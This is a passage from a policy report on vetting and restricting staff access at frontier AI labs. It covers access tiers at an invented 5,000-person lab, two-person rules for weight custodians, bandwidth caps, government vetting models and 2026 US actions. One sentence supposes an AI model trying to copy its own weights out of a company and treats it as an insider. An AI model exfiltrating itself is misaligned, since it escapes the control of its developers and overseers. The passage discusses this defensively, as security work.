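A report from a colleague helps only if the lab can act on it, usually by restricting the reported person's access while security staff investigate. The port, airport and nuclear programs already have procedures for granting and withdrawing access, many of which would work at an AI lab. Other parts of these programs would need different information, and a few would do almost nothing against a recruited engineer.

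### What to keep from the existing programs

The table lists eight parts of the existing programs, with an assessment of whether each would expose or hinder an employee whom a foreign state had recruited or placed.

| Element | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Usable unchanged | A programmer abroad who uses a stolen name cannot easily appear in person with documents and fingerprints |
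| Criminal history | Of little use | Courts have nothing on a recruit until investigators catch them |
| Watchlist check | Usable with new data | Matching names works, but officials would have to search counterintelligence files instead of a list of suspected terrorists |
| Psychological assessment | Of little use | A calm and capable engineer can work for another state |
| Access tied to a credential | Usable unchanged | A lab can withdraw access whatever the cause for concern |
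| Recurrent checks | Usable with new data | Most recruitment comes after hiring, but it shows up in outside jobs, payments and travel more than in arrests |
| Peer observation | Usable with new data | Nuclear workers learn to notice impairment, while lab staff would need examples such as borrowed badges and hidden devices |
| Appeal | Usable unchanged | Most people whom a check flags will be innocent, and some can show why |

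The watchlist verdict is the most debatable, because a search of counterintelligence records would find only people already under suspicion. The search would still be worth doing, because it is cheap and a single match could matter more than hundreds of alerts about debts.

A lab login can control more than a port card, which opens a gate. It can determine which files, models and rooms a person reaches, and security staff can narrow that access gradually. OpenAI said it restricted Abdulrahman Alfozan's access in stages before suspending it, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The company also agreed with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disrupting the investigation.

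The federal government already combines several of these elements for staff who have no access to classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that investigators look harder at people in riskier "public trust" jobs, and that the automated checks that follow also vary with the risk.

Criminal and psychological checks are more useful against other dangers. Technicians, electricians and contractors at a data center work beside power and cooling equipment, where someone intent on violence or sabotage could do great harm. That threat resembles the one at a chemical plant, and a lab would have good reason to want a criminal-history check, a terrorist watchlist check and perhaps a psychological assessment for those workers. Identity proofing is useful for every role, since North Korean programmers have repeatedly found remote jobs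 under other people's names. None of these checks would stop a saboteur with a clean record whom a state had chosen for the job.

### Proposals written for AI labs

Most current plans take their terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop. A lab at SL3 could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Only levels near the top of the scale protect against a state. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is an insider with a state's support, so a lab at SL3 might still be exposed to such a person.

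According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), one of RAND's priorities was to reduce the number of people authorized to use sensitive systems. Later proposals add detail about how to choose and watch those who remain authorized.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the Task Force cautions that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

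| Proposal | Screening | Watching and supporting staff | Limits on access | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | From baseline checks up to interviews with the person and their references | From periodic criminal checks and account audits up to intensive monitoring | Two people for critical operations on weights; escorts in protected rooms | Optional, but possibly necessary |
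| Nevo | A process for staff with sensitive access, which CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop | Clear procedures for staff who receive threats or notice suspicious activity | Hardened interfaces to the weights, with limits on speed | Designs the screening and tests the defenses |
| Just Security | Immigration status and government lists for most staff, a contacts review for some, a clearance-style review for a few | Logs of prompts and responses; continuous vetting in the most sensitive roles | Separation of staff from controlled information they may not see | Keeps secret files and sends recommendations |

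The Task Force took its terminology from RAND, Nevo's essay builds on his RAND work, and Just Security cites the Task Force's standard in support of its own scheme. Their agreement on tiers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

They differ most on whether a company can do the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but list whether private vetting is sufficient at all as an open question. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web edition of the standard, describes two options. In the first, government investigators and adjudicators do the work under a formal partnership, which gives the most assurance but may need new legal authority. The second is the five-level scheme, which labs could start without the government.

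Under that scheme, a lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than the three or five years at nuclear plants. Even so, it might not have caught Linwei Ding in time. He was hired in May 2019 and began copying files in May 2022. He would have been due for rescreening that same month on the 18-month cycle and in August 2022 on the 13-month cycle.

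### Access tiers at an invented lab

An access tier is a group of jobs that have the same level of access and get the same depth of screening and monitoring. The table divides the 5,000 staff of the invented lab in the base-rate example into five tiers. The numbers are made up, and the measures draw on the proposals above.

| Tier | Staff | What they can reach | Screening | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
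| 1 | 1,800 office, kitchen and cleaning staff | Ordinary work areas | Identity in person, criminal record, right to work | Escort in restricted rooms |
| 2 | 2,000 product engineers | Product code and released models | Tier 1 checks and a declaration of outside work | No access to training code |
| 3 | 900 researchers and safety testers | Unreleased models | Tier 2 checks and questions about foreign contacts, money and travel | Logged prompts and responses |
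| 4 | 270 training engineers, data-center designers and senior executives | Training methods, system designs and strategy | Tier 3 checks and interviews with the person and their references | Separate code repositories and controlled doors |
| 5 | 30 custodians | Model weights and the controls on them | Full clearance-style review, repeated every 13 months | Two custodians for every transfer |

The tiers follow access instead of rank. Junior engineers who work on training have hands-on access to the weights and the training process, but get less scrutiny than executives, according to *AI Integrity* (2026). Mei and Daniel, the two invented engineers from the discussion of foreign ties, would both be in Tier 4 and answer the same questions. Executives belong in Tier 4 too, because of what they know about the company's plans. Somebody must make sure that executives fill in their own forms, as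 Jensen Huang's account of his clearance illustrates.

Ranking people only by their access to model weights would have put Ding and Alfozan near the bottom, because Ding took designs for chips and data-center systems and Alfozan worked on products. Prosecutors say Alfozan entered a conference room without authorization, so either the door was not set up to keep him out or he got around it. Under the SL5 standard, the most protected rooms would have pairs of interlocking doors to stop one person from following another inside.

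A full government investigation costs $5,410. Dividing the staff into tiers would cut the total from about $27 million for everyone to about $1.6 million for the 300 people in Tiers 4 and 5.

It also makes the results easier to use. A foreign service will concentrate on people with valuable access, so suppose three of the lab's five recruits are among those 300. The invented check from the earlier example, which finds 80 percent of recruits and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, would flag two or three of them and about 15 innocent people. Roughly one in seven flagged people would be a recruit, compared with one in 64 when the lab checked everyone. But the lab would not be looking closely at the other two recruits.

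A wrong decision would also usually do less harm. The lab could move an engineer with unexplained foreign income from Tier 4 to Tier 2 on full pay while it makes inquiries, instead of dismissing them. New employees could also start in a lower tier and move up when their checks are complete, which suits companies that hire quickly. The Task Force would allow provisional access during vetting if the lab added other safeguards.

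Tier 4 is the weak point because, as RAND notes in a follow-up to its 2024 report, training methods are far harder to contain than weights. At a lab where most engineers can read the training code, Tier 4 might include 2,000 people instead of 270, and the savings would largely disappear. A lab would have to reorganize its code and meetings before the tiers were much use.

### Why limits on access help when screening fails

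Even "world-class personnel security" cannot remove the risk of foreign agents, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Unlike screening, a limit on access restricts recruits nobody suspects as well as suspected ones.

The rule that two custodians must approve every transfer shows how much this can help. Suppose each of the 30 custodians has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign state, much higher than the rate across the lab because states would target custodians.

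1. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74 percent.
2. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 26 percent. If one person can copy the weights alone, that is the lab's exposure.
3. The chance that exactly one does is about 22 percent.
4. The chance that at least two do is what remains, a little under 4 percent.

The rule cuts the exposure to about a seventh without identifying anyone. Two recruits would also have to be on duty together, and rotating the pairs makes that harder to arrange.

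The calculation assumes that one custodian's recruitment has no effect on another's. That is too optimistic, because a spy may recruit people they know, as John Walker did. The second custodian may also approve requests without reading them. A lab could reduce that problem by requiring the second custodian to enter a reason and by auditing a sample of approvals.

Bandwidth limits also protect weights well, but they do little to protect ideas. The Task Force would keep the weights in isolated systems and physically restrict how much data can leave them. If the weights file were two terabytes and the connection carried one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The 2,000 pages that Ding took might come to 20 megabytes and would take 20 seconds to copy.

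A lab can also test limits on access without known spies, which it would need to test vetting. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems, some of them with an insider's login. If the testers can take the weights, the lab learns without a real theft that its limits have failed. The limits would also constrain an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a kind of insider, and background investigations don't apply to it.

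The restrictions would hamper the labs' work. Under the SL5 standard, staff could not write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and each of those systems would have to be in a single building. The drafters admit that this could make training across several distant sites impractical. Because companies that compete on speed will resist, the Task Force asks them only to be ready to adopt the strictest rules within six months of deciding to.

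### Three ways to run the program

Someone also has to decide who gets into each tier. The existing programs offer two models, and current federal policy suggests another.

| Who decides | Secret intelligence | Liability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, as for port workers | Officials can act on files the lab never sees | The lab can point to a federal requirement | To the agency, which can withhold classified evidence |
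| The company under a regulator's standard, as at nuclear plants | The company sees only what the law lets it see | The company answers to the worker and to the regulator | To impartial managers at the company, under federal rules |
| The company with government advice | Officials keep the files and send a recommendation | The company answers for a decision it may be unable to explain | No federal right unless Congress creates one |

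Having the government decide who passes screening makes the best use of secret intelligence and gives a lab the most legal protection, since the exceptions in employment law depend on a federal requirement. Judges would probably defer to the agency, as they have on security clearances since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. That deference would make it hard for an engineer whom officials had confused with someone else to get the decision overturned in court.

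It would also give officials power over private research. They could use delays or refusals as leverage in a dispute with a company. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how suddenly a federal decision can cut off a lab's foreign staff. Congress could limit the danger by setting deadlines and requiring independent review.

Under a regulator's standard, the company would still make the screening decisions, which makes sense since it knows what each job gives access to. The standard could also require labs to tell one another about people they had turned away, as nuclear operators do. But no agency regulates AI labs the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors. CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which Nevo would involve in screening, would need new powers to enforce the standard. Regulation also would not help a company spot a recruit whose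 name appears only in an FBI file.

Advice is the quickest to arrange, because officials can offer it without a new law, but an unexplained recommendation is hard for the lab to defend in court and hard for the employee to challenge. Giving security clearances to a few security officers at each lab would help, because agencies could then explain their concerns to someone who understands the employee's work. Nevo wants key people in industry to get clearances faster for this purpose.

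The tiers need not all be screened the same way. A published standard would suit the 4,700 people in Tiers 1 to 3, because their checks are routine and the government has little to add. The 30 custodians are few enough for federal investigators to examine each one, and important enough to justify a government decision. The 270 people in Tier 4 are the hardest to assign to either approach, because many are foreign researchers whom the lab most needs to keep but whose ties abroad would raise questions.

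### What Washington has done

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The text published by the White House lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things the partnerships may cover, along with sharing threat intelligence and joint security exercises. It does not specify which employees the agencies would vet, which records they would search or what recourse a rejected person would have.

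The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the partnerships as voluntary, but some companies may not feel free to refuse. In that national security memorandum, Trump told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and several labs want those contracts.

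The 120 days ended on October 3. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their partnerships, so a lab could be getting help with vetting without any announcement.

Around the same time, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House panel under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the panel had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's proper role, so its report is due around early February 2027. Its charter covers AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, relaying The Wall Street Journal. The panel is to recommend improvements under existing authorities, but mandatory vetting of lab staff would probably need new ones.

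At its first meeting the Force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton afterward told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage "are realities". He mentioned the OpenAI case without calling it state-sponsored. Staff vetting is not on the published list of tasks, although the infrastructure or law enforcement committee could take it up. Two of the panel's leaders are well suited to that work. Clayton, as director of national intelligence, oversees the rules for security clearances, and Scott Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the standards for vetting other federal workers.

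Congress has focused on AI models. Crowell & Moring's November survey of AI legislation, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), covers bills that would make developers report incidents, build shutdown switches or stop work on superintelligence, but mentions no requirement to vet staff. It gives each bill only a few sentences, so it could have left out a clause on personnel. The nearest opening for such a requirement may be the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of AI developers. Lawmakers could extend those audits to insider security, but unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
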